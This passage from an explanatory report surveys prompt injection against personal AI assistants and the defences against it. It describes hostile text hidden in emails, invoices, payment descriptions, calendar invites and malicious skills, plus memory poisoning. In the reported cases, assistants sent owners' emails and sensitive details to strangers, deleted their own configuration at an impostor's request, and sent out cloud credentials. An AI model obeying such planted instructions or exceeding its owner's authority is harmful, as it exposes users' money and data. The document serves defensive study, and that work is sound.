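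A single email can try to deceive both a person, through phishing, and their AI assistant, through prompt injection. *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026) describes emails that the security company Barracuda reported in October. One had a password-protected attachment for the human reader and hidden text meant to influence how an AI assistant summarised the message. A user who had ignored the email might then see it marked urgent in her assistant's summary. Another contained hidden instructions for the assistant to list a change to a vendor's payment details as a priority task. This resembles the plumber's forged invoice, but the target was a company's employee.

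"The Confused Deputy," a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes a compiler that had permission to write usage statistics into a protected directory, where the company also kept its billing records. A user without access to that directory asked the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The deputy in the title is the compiler, which used its own authority on behalf of a user who had less.

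An assistant that uses its user's bank login to pay a fraudster is also a confused deputy, but Hardy's remedy is hard to apply here. He wanted whoever names a file to supply the permission to use it, which works if the program can tell who is asking for what. The writer of an invoice isn't a caller who can supply permissions, and the user did authorise a payment. The error is that the model took the payee from the wrong source.

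A flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, was closer to Hardy's original. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI agent security* that the firm Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could fake the click that starts one of the assistant's built-in tasks and make it read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attack didn't require deceiving the language model, because the flaw was in conventional code that failed to check whether the click was real.

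### Why a stranger's text can work as a command

The software developer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022 by analogy with SQL injection, as he recalls in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). In an SQL injection, a website pastes a visitor's text into a database command, so a visitor who types part of a command can get the database to run it. Programmers can reliably prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text.

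A language model has no second channel, since its whole context reaches it as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write s for the provider's standing instructions, u for the user's request and d for the email that the assistant has opened. The model produces a reply y with probability

$$P(y \mid s, u, d)$$

and all three inputs can influence it in the same way. Providers can put markers around d and train the model to distrust instructions inside them. But the markers are tokens as well, and distrust is a tendency that the model has learned, with nothing to enforce it.

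A provider also can't make y independent of d, because a summary has to depend on the email it summarises. It can't have the model ignore all instructions in d either. The genuine invoice includes instructions to pay within 14 days and quote a reference number, and the user wants the assistant to follow them. So the assistant has to judge which of the invoice's instructions fall within her request. An instruction such as "Please use our new bank account" is hard even for people to judge, because a real plumber may have changed banks.

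Markers and structure help models resist injected instructions. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,200 controlled experiments in which 13 models read web pages containing such instructions, with the pages presented in four formats. Smaller models followed the instructions up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. Compliance was lower when the format preserved the page's structure, which gives the model clues about what is a comment or a heading. But an attacker can try many wordings, and a model may respond differently to the same wording from one attempt to the next. Gavish writes that prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on."

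### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft, because the attacker then has no data to steal, no way to get instructions to the model, or no way to receive the data.

A useful personal assistant tends to have all three. When it opens the inbox to find the plumber's invoice, it gains access to the user's correspondence and is exposed to messages that anyone could have written. When it replies to the plumber, it sends information to an outsider. Removing its ability to send email would not be enough because, as Willison points out, loading an image or showing the user a link to click can also carry data to an outsider. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*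 (2026), OpenClaw can also take in messages from iMessage, WhatsApp, Telegram and Discord.

Willison lists more than a dozen such attacks that researchers had reported since April 2023 against commercial products, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The companies promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the attack used to send data out. People who build their own assistant from OpenClaw, a few skills and some connected accounts have no company to make these fixes for them.

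The three conditions apply to data theft, but other attacks don't require all three. An assistant can be made to delete photographs or pay the wrong person without any private data leaving. Even an assistant that only answers questions can be made to mislead its user, as Vissers and Van hamme (2026) showed in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*. Their security firm, Blue41, sent €0.02 to a customer of the digital bank Bunq, with instructions in the payment's description field. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it read the description and could then deliver a convincing, personalised phishing message inside the banking app. Bunq's assistant is a business agent, but a personal assistant that reads its user's bank statements would read the same text.

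### Email, calendars and web pages

Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, describe the indirect form of the attack. Some of their tests used an application they had built, in which GPT-4 answered questions using a simulated search engine. In one test, a short instruction in the middle of a Wikipedia article led the model to search for a phrase, and the search result contained the main instructions. A filter that inspected only the article would have missed them. Another attack worked even though the model had to decode the instructions first. The researchers also hid an instruction in a picture, and a model that reads images followed it.

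Three years later, researchers were running similar attacks on assistants with access to real services. In August 2026 Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, showed how to attack someone using Claude in Chrome with a single email. The victim only had to ask the assistant to summarize the inbox. According to Notebookcheck, the assistant then leaked the contents of Gmail and shared the victim's entire Google Drive with the attacker, who also took over the victim's Slack, X and Claude accounts. The attack worked even in a mode where the assistant asks before acting.

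In another demonstration, Zenity researchers used a calendar invitation to hijack Comet, Perplexity's AI browser. They reached files on the user's computer and, CTech also reports, compromised the user's password manager account. Keeping passwords out of the model's context, as Muse does, protects the passwords, but an attacker could still trick the assistant into using an account that is signed in. Zenity's demonstrations show that such attacks could succeed against products on sale, but these few successes don't show how often they would.

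### Tools and skills from strangers

The model reads each tool's description to decide when to call the tool, so whoever writes the description writes part of the model's context. Skills are riskier because the user installs them for the assistant to follow, so a malicious skill doesn't need to disguise its instructions as data.

*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) recounts an early example of this problem, a campaign against OpenClaw users called ClawHavoc. Koi Security disclosed it on 1 February 2026 after auditing ClawHub, the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. The attackers gave their skills names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings. Once installed, the skills ran programs that collected browser passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. Publishing on ClawHub required only one file and an account more than a week old. By 5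 February, investigators had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677 of them.

Estimates of how common such skills are vary widely. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) cites Koi's count, *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites estimates from Cisco and from a larger survey, and *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) presents its own estimate.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
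|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, in *ClawHub Security Signals* | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 (later 824, as ClawHub grew) | 12% at the first count |
| Cisco, March 2026, in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | More than 800 | Roughly 20% |
| Larger survey, in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 from public registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits*, 20 April 2026 | 66,157 on ClawHub | 627 | 0.9% |

Part of the difference is timing, since ClawHub grew very quickly after the campaign, and part is the standard of proof. *From Instructions to Exploits* first identified 2,473 suspicious skills. After the researchers ran them and reviewed the results by hand, 627 of them, about a quarter, proved malicious. By 15 July only 23 of the 627 were still identifiable in the registry, all labelled malicious or suspicious, but removing a skill does not help users whose passwords it has already copied.

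Most of these skills contained familiar malware. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 607 offered a harmless-looking task but first required the user or the assistant to install something else, which was the real attack. A few came closer to prompt injection by rewriting the assistant's identity and goals. The counts in the table therefore reflect poor marketplace security more than how easily a model mistakes data for commands.

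A skill can also change after the user has checked it. In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that attackers had copied existing skills and only later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be lower, since some people may have downloaded a skill more than once or before the attackers added the code.

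### Poisoned memory and pasted requests

An injected instruction normally lasts as long as the context it is in. But if the assistant saves it to memory, the instruction can affect conversations months later. Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as an outsider getting unauthorised instructions or false facts into the assistant's memory, which the assistant then treats as the user's own preferences.

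Microsoft found companies trying prompt injection for marketing. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers identified 50 different prompts from 31 companies, in fields that included health, finance and law. Typically, the company's website had a button offering to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in, asking it to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. Every case involved a real business, and free software for making such buttons was available. How well the technique worked varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce some of the earlier reports.

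In March, a user might click such a button on a plumbing firm's page about frozen pipes. When she asks for a plumber in October, her assistant recommends that firm, and she has no reason to connect the recommendation to the click. Because the request entered her assistant as though she had typed it, even a model that could perfectly separate its user's words from everyone else's would have saved the note.

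The same is true when someone persuades the user to paste in a harmful request, another route that Microsoft lists. An attacker might post a long prompt on a forum, advertised as a way to tidy an inbox, with an instruction in the middle to forward the user's invoices to a stranger. The attacker deceives the user, as in phishing, and the assistant then follows what appear to be her instructions.

### When a stranger simply asks

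Attackers don't always need to hide their instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to break six OpenClaw assistants that had their own email accounts and took part in Discord group chats. Each assistant ran on an isolated virtual machine and had a user, called its owner. Two used Claude Opus 4.6 and four used the open-weight model Kimi K2.5.

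The assistants did most of what people other than their owners asked, as long as the request didn't look harmful. One researcher told an assistant called Ash that he was short of time and needed a list of recent emails. Ash sent him a file of 124, most of which had nothing to do with him, and later the full text of nine. Another assistant, Jarvis, refused to give out a Social Security number that was in its owner's mail. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis sent it, including the Social Security number, bank account and medical details.

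One researcher tried to impersonate Ash's owner by changing their Discord name to the owner's, but Ash detected that the user ID was wrong and refused to cooperate. The researcher then opened a new private chat, where Ash had no record of the earlier exchange. There, Ash accepted the name and followed orders to delete its memory and configuration files and reassign administrative access.

The researchers also poisoned Ash's memory. One of them persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link in its memory to the document, which he could still edit. He later added special days with their own rules of behaviour. Ash followed them, tried to get other assistants to shut down, and shared the document with another assistant without being asked. Checking the note when Ash saved it would not have caught this, because he added the harmful text later.

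An assistant resisted more than 14 variations of cruder attacks, which used encoded instructions, commands written in an image and fake administrator messages. The attacks that succeeded were mostly plausible requests from someone who sounded friendly, hurried or upset. Shapira and colleagues tested whether such failures exist and did not estimate how often they happen. They also ran the assistants on an early version of OpenClaw with unrestricted access to the command line, so a more cautious set-up might have limited the damage.

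*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a public challenge in which anyone could email Fiu, the author's OpenClaw assistant, and try to make it reveal a file of secrets. Fiu received more than 6,000 emails, some posing as an emergency or a compliance audit, and never leaked the secrets. Two of the assistants in *Agents of Chaos* ran on the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, but carried out most of the requests they got from strangers.

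The tasks explain at least some of the difference. Fiu had one secret to protect and a rule that named the file. It was also instructed not to answer emails, so attackers got little feedback. After about 500 emails, it noted in its memory that they looked like a coordinated security exercise. Irarrázaval found that obvious attacks made Fiu more suspicious of other emails in the same batch, so he switched to processing each email in a fresh context. An ordinary user wants her assistant to reply to people, and she can't list in advance everything in her inbox that it should keep private.

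### Attempts in the wild and confirmed harm

Prompt injections appear on the public web, but they are rare and mostly crude. Khodayari and colleagues analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injected instructions on 11,700 pages, or about one affected page per 100,000 addresses. Around 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display. A few templates accounted for most cases, and their purposes included disrupting AI systems, improving a company's reputation, protecting content and detecting bots.

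Google searched for prompt injections in an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month. It looked for known phrases first, then used its Gemini model and finally human reviewers. It found pranks, attempts to boost a business in AI answers and requests that AI systems stay away. A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and Google thought many of these were experiments by individual site owners. Malicious detections rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security firm Forcepoint published its own evidence of live attacks in the same week, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*.

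These scans probably understate the risk to personal assistants because they can't see private inboxes or calendars, and Google's scan also left out most social media. An attacker can email a chosen victim directly, whereas text on a web page reaches that victim only if their assistant visits the page.

Zenity, Blue41, Greshake and colleagues, and *Agents of Chaos* all report demonstrations by researchers. The Barracuda emails and Microsoft's memory prompts came from outsiders with something to gain, but finding such a message doesn't show that an assistant followed it or that anyone lost money.

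The evidence of harm from malicious skills is firmer, at least among people who use coding agents. ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that fake copies of popular coding skills installed a data-stealing program. On 26 November the company AIR Security counted 487 public code repositories that still carried the malicious files. Twenty of these belonged to real developers, and the attacker had used a stolen access token to alter them. One of the skills was still on a marketplace, where it had passed three independent security audits.

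Harm from a prompt injection is hard to confirm. If an injection makes an assistant recommend the wrong plumber, the user may never suspect anything, and a password that turns up for sale could have leaked in many other ways.

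## Training and filtering against prompt injection

A provider can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training the model to disregard instructions in untrusted content, or by running a separate program, called a classifier, that looks for attacks. Either might stop an assistant from obeying the hidden line in the forged plumber's invoice. How often these defenses fail matters because, if both do, the assistant still has access to the user's bank account.

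### Ranking instructions by source

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes one such training method, in which a model learns to rank instructions by their source. The provider's standing instructions come first, the user's requests second, and text from tools and web pages last. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo (trained it further) on two kinds of example. In the first, the instructions agree. They split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to satisfy all of them. In the second, a lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the lower one.

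The training taught the model to ignore every instruction in web pages and tool output. This rule is too broad for a personal assistant, which has to follow some of the instructions in a genuine invoice. After training, the model resisted attacks better, including some types that were not in its training data, but it also refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks.

Ranking instructions doesn't help if the attacker's text arrives as the user's own request. In an internal security exercise in February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The prompt looked routine, but one step told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Attackers can also lie about their rank, as Schneier and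 Barath Raghavan point out in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

### Fine-tuning on attacked examples

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) makes it harder for untrusted content to pass as the user's request. Ordinary software puts the two in separate fields, divided by special markers, and deletes those markers wherever they appear in the content. The researchers then fine-tuned small open models on everyday text tasks. Some tasks had a second instruction planted in the content field, and the models were trained to ignore it. After training, simple handwritten attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time. But an attack that used the model's internal calculations to search for an effective string of characters still succeeded more than half the time.

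*SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2024) also shows the model what it should not do. Each training example has an input x with an injection in it, a good reply y<sub>w</sub> that does the user's task, and a bad reply y<sub>l</sub> that obeys the injection. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

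where π<sub>θ</sub> is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability before training, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model near its starting point. The quantity shrinks as the good reply becomes likelier relative to the bad one. Nobody has to write the attacks by hand, because a program can paste an instruction from one training example into the content of another.

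SecAlign cut the success rate of attacks found by automated search to below 15%. On one Llama model, StruQ lowered scores on a standard test of answer quality by only 4.5%, and SecAlign barely changed them. However, these tests mostly gave the model one short passage, whereas an assistant has an inbox and a set of tools. Meta later built a much larger version, SecAlign-70B, and entered it in a public attack competition run by the security company Gray Swan, where attackers succeeded against it more often than against any Claude or GPT model.

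### Training against an automated attacker

A model trained on fixed examples learns about attacks that somebody has already thought of. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by self-play and used to harden its models. OpenAI did this because human testers could not keep pace and the latest models had already mastered the usual tests. In self-play, two models learn by competing. The attacker earns a reward when its planted text makes the defender do something the user didn't want, and the defender earns one for resisting. As the defender improves, the attacker has to find new methods, which become new training material.

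The defender also needs a reward for finishing the user's task, since a model trained only to resist attacks could get a perfect score by doing nothing. OpenAI reports that its hardened models remained highly capable. The training doesn't cover attacks that the automated attacker never tries, so a person with an unfamiliar trick may still get through.

### Classifiers that check what goes in and out

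A classifier is trained on labelled examples to sort text into categories, in this case attacks and everything else. Since it doesn't have to do the user's task, it can be small and fast. Anthropic uses one classifier, which it calls a probe, to inspect the results of tool calls before the model acts on them, and another to inspect the model's proposed actions and block dangerous ones. Microsoft combines a filter called Prompt Shields with "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so that the model can recognize it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

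Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms when injections are rare. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of injections and wrongly flags one harmless item in 1,000. Suppose also that one item in 100,000 contains an injection, roughly the rate that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web. Among 10 million items, the classifier would catch 95 of 100 injections and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so more than 99% of its warnings would be wrong. A user whose assistant reads 200 items a day would lose a genuine message, or have to answer a needless question, about every five days. A provider can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more attacks.

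### How researchers measure resistance

A useful test therefore has to count failed tasks as well as successful attacks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) counts both. It simulates an office with mail and a calendar, a Slack workspace, a travel-booking service and a bank, and sets 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill saved in a file. The researchers plant an attacker's instruction in something the assistant has to read during the task, which gives 629 attacked cases. Ordinary code then checks the simulated accounts to see where the money went, so the score doesn't depend on what the assistant reports.

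AgentDojo measures the share of tasks an assistant completes when nobody attacks, the share of attacked tasks it completes without harm, and the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker reaches their goal. Adding an off-the-shelf injection detector to GPT-4o reduced the attacker's success rate from about 58% to about 8%, but the share of tasks completed when nobody attacks also fell, from about 69% to about 41%.

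AgentDojo's standard attacks are fixed, so a defence can do well against them but fail against new ones. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Gray Swan competition that recruited people to invent attacks. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models for a share of $40,000. The 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools, write code or operate a screen. In one, a user asks for her urgent emails, and the attacker controls the text of a marketing email in her inbox. The attacker tries to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In nearly all scenarios, the assistant's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack.

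Attackers succeeded 8,648 times. The share of attempts that succeeded ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all 37. Attacks succeeded 4.8% of the time in tool-calling scenarios, which are the closest to what a personal assistant does, compared with 2.5% in coding scenarios. More capable models were not reliably safer, and the developer's training seemed to matter more than capability.

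Attackers in the competition had the advantage of reading the conversation and knowing exactly which action they had to trigger, but they had only one turn to do it. Most of the models ran with their reasoning switched off, which may have made them easier to fool. Several of the companies whose models were attacked helped design the scenarios, and some of their staff are co-authors.

Dziemian and colleagues then turned 2,679 of the successful attacks into a benchmark and ran it on every model. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Developers therefore learn little about how a strong model will fail by testing a weak one, but an attacker who defeats the strongest model can probably use the same text on others.

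### The newest figures

Gray Swan updates the benchmark as new attacks appear. The version in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, has 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. Gemini 3.7 Flash was the strongest of the other developers' models, at 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when operating a screen, where an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 4.1% of the time. No attempts succeeded when it only called tools. Anthropic released Fable 5.1's successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

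Scores can change considerably between versions of a benchmark. TechFeed reported in August that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, on a version with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The same model's rate was 4.8% on the September version, which also had some changes to the set-up.

OpenAI uses its own tests, so its results can't be ranked against these. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, in which the hostile text is in the user's message, but only 97.13% of indirect ones, so about 2.9% of indirect attacks worked. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) put the figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 3.77%. Dots run on a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

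The evidence on Google's newest generation of models comes from PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security. Its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor says that *FrontierBreach* broke Gemini 4 Carbon and that it knows of no other benchmark that has.

### What repeated attempts add up to

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

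$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

Anthropic reports that single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time in an older Gray Swan benchmark. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts would be 1 − 0.999<sup>100</sup>, or about 9.5%. The reported figure was only 5 to 6%, even though the attempts were adaptive. The attacker could revise them in response to the defence, which should have raised the success rate. Other models show the same pattern, including Opus 4.5 in an earlier test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

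| Model | Success on one attempt | Attempts | Expected if independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 15 | 1.5% | 1.0% |

Rounding may explain the smallest gaps. Anthropic's detailed counts for Fable 5.1 show five successful attacks in 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and 15 independent attempts at that rate would give almost exactly the reported 1.0%. A true rate of 0.06% for Opus 4.7 would also explain its result. Rounding can't explain the gap for Opus 4.5, where 100 independent attempts should almost always have included a successful attack, but in more than a third of cases none succeeded.

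The likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. Suppose that 93 situations in 100 are immune and that each attempt works 1.43% of the time in the other seven. The average is still 0.1% per attempt, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds only 5.3% of the time overall, because repeated attempts never work in the 93 immune situations. In the seven vulnerable ones, at least one succeeds 76% of the time. The average therefore understates the risk for a user whose inbox and tools make her vulnerable, and she has no way of knowing that they do.

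Low rates also add up across users. An email that reached all of Muse's 3 million weekly users and fooled one in 1,000 of their assistants would fool 3,000 assistants. This only illustrates scale, since the Claude figures don't apply to Muse and spam filters would stop some of the emails.

An attacker can also beat the average success rate, because anyone can open an account with a consumer assistant, privately test hundreds of versions of an email on it, and send out only the one that works. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. The risk from a mass mailing therefore depends on the success rate of the attacker's best message, which can be hundreds of times the average. That rate should be somewhat lower for other users, because their inboxes differ from the attacker's test account.

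### Attackers who adapt

Many published defences looked strong because they were tested on attacks that weren't designed to defeat them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections with methods tailored to each, including automated search, reinforcement learning and attacks devised by people. Against most of the defences, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The defences included training, filtering and changes to the prompt, so the result applies to more than one technique.

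Anthropic's system card has a more recent example involving coding agents. Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 40 scenarios, and 2.7% of the attempts succeeded. Gray Swan then trained a stronger Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. Against the same model in the same scenarios, without probes, 90.9% of its attempts succeeded. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker's advantage unrealistic, because it trained on the test scenarios and a real attacker would not know its target so well. Even so, the 2.7% rate evidently depended as much on the attacker as on Opus 5.

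Against Fable 5.1, the stronger Shade succeeded in 56.9% of attempts without probes and 12.8% with them. All of the successes without probes occurred when another classifier, which Anthropic runs to stop people from using Fable for hacking, diverted requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which then followed the injections. The classifier diverted about 64% of requests. No attack worked in the 2,826 requests that Fable answered itself, though this may overstate Fable's resistance, since the diverted requests could have contained the most dangerous attacks. The diversions show that two safeguards can interfere with each other, and Anthropic says it is working on the problem.

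Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones, so an attacker who had practised on Fable 5.1 and its probes may succeed more often than Shade did.

### Whether training can ever be enough

OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, was unlikely ever to be fully solved. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre gave a technical reason that month in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which is that language models do not internally separate commands from data. It therefore advised designers to limit the damage a successful injection can do. Anthropic's engineers agree that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective". Schneier said in August 2025, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

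The best reply is that attack success rates have fallen quickly. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, attackers who had 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 while it operated a screen succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with safeguards on. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14. In September, Shade had 200 attempts in each of 14 such scenarios against Fable 5.1 and succeeded in two. If the scenarios were the same, that is a large improvement in seven months. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* made a stronger claim, based on a test in which no attack succeeded in any of 129 browser scenarios.

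A score of zero doesn't show that the true failure rate is zero. When nothing goes wrong in n independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, so 129 clean scenarios are compatible with a failure in about 2.3% of similar ones. In Anthropic's later browser test of 110 scenarios, attackers also succeeded against Opus 5 in none with all safeguards on, but in seven with them off. For both tests, the 3/n bound covers only the kinds of attack that the testers included.

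The two sides partly mean different things by "solved". Nobody has proved that training will stop the next attack, and the sceptics are right that falling average attack success rates don't prove it. But people also pay forged invoices, and an assistant that paid them less often than its user would make her safer from that fraud, even if it still made mistakes. The comparison fails when many users share one model, because a message that defeats the model may work on a large share of them the same morning, while a con artist has to persuade each person separately. That is a reason to accept a trained model's judgement for sorting newsletters but to want stronger safeguards before it moves money. Dziemian and colleagues, including the co-authors from the companies that train these models, call for designs that restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from steering it.

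## System designs that limit what a deceived assistant can do

Even when attackers deceive the model, designers can limit what they gain. The model can propose actions while ordinary software approves or blocks them using fixed rules that an email can't change. If a forged invoice fools the model, for example, the software can still block the payment to the fraudster's account.

The software that enforces an assistant's limits has to be out of the assistant's reach. Engineers at Microsoft, writing about business agents, warn that an agent could bypass any control it can access with a single tool call. In *Agents of Chaos*, the OpenClaw assistant Ash followed an impostor's orders to delete its own configuration files, which would have removed any spending limit stored in them.

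The simplest rule is to ask the user before every action, but Anthropic reports that users paid less attention to each permission prompt the more they saw. In its telemetry, users approved about 93% of prompts. These requests came from coding work, and most of them probably deserved approval, so the figure doesn't measure carelessness. But it suggests that a prompt about a forged invoice would arrive after many harmless ones.

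### Permissions, sandboxes and credential brokers

Least privilege is the principle that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Anthropic's *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for companies, describes it as granting "the narrowest capability that still completes the task". To deal with the plumber, the assistant has to read his messages, pay an existing payee and add a calendar entry. It doesn't need to create payees, delete mail or open the user's medical letters.

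Permissions can also expire. The software vendor Adwave gives each agent session a token that lasts 15 minutes. The token limits which services the session can use and how risky its actions can be. A session that only writes a digest can read data but not change it, and the agent can't widen its own permissions without approval.

OpenClaw's optional sandbox runs each session's tools in a separate container, a walled-off part of the computer. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* notes that OpenClaw's own documentation calls the sandbox "not a perfect security boundary".

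Sandboxes work better with limits on outgoing traffic. The NVIDIA team that tests AI systems by attacking them considers it mandatory to block connections to arbitrary sites. If the assistant can connect only to the user's mail provider, her bank and the plumber's booking page, it can't upload her bank statement to an attacker's server. But it could still email the statement to the attacker, because the mail provider is on the list. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, point out that a sandbox doesn't prevent misuse of the functions it allows. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude* describes a case in which files went to an attacker's account at an approved address. Anthropic fixed this by letting through only requests that carried the machine's own token.

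A credential broker lets an assistant use an account without seeing the password. In Adwave's version, the assistant's request leaves the sandbox with no credential attached. A separate program, the proxy, finds the permission that the user granted, decrypts the matching token, adds it to the request, sends the request on and records it. The token never enters the model's context, so the model can't reveal it. However, the model can still send harmful requests through the broker. If the broker adds the bank token to every payment request, a deceived model could still transfer the user's money.

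### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

To block one payment and allow another from the same account, the software must track where the account number came from. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, does this. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works and then adds to it.

CaMeL builds on Willison's 2023 "dual LLM" pattern, which uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request but not the emails, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python that sets out every step. The quarantined model reads the emails, but it has no tools and can only fill in values the program needs. Conventional software called the interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

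An ordinary assistant's reply depends on the provider's instructions s, the user's request u and the email d that it has opened. CaMeL's privileged model instead writes a program c with probability

$$P(c \mid s, u)$$

Since d is missing from this expression, nothing in the email can influence which steps the program contains.

A simplified program for paying the plumber might look like this:

```python
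email = find_email(sender="plumber", about="invoice")
bill = ask_reader("Which account and amount does this give?", email)
send_money(recipient=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and stores the email without showing it to the privileged model. In the second line, the quarantined model reads the invoice, including any white text on a white background. If that text contains hidden instructions to attach the user's bank statement to a reply and save a note that the plumber has changed banks, neither happens, because the program has no line that opens a statement, sends a reply or writes to memory. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal model of such systems, reports a similar email test in which the correct message went out despite the injection.

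*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a computer-checked analysis of these designs, concludes that an injection cannot add a call and can only make an answer wrong. A wrong answer is still enough for the fraud to succeed. If the quarantined model returns the fraudster's account number, the third line pays him, even though the program has run exactly as written.

CaMeL therefore attaches labels, which it calls capabilities, to every value. They record the value's sources and who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their labels. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that examines the call, its arguments and their labels and then allows or refuses it. Nikolaou and colleagues write a rule for payments as

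$$\text{send money} \Rightarrow \neg(\text{recipient tainted} \lor \text{amount tainted})$$

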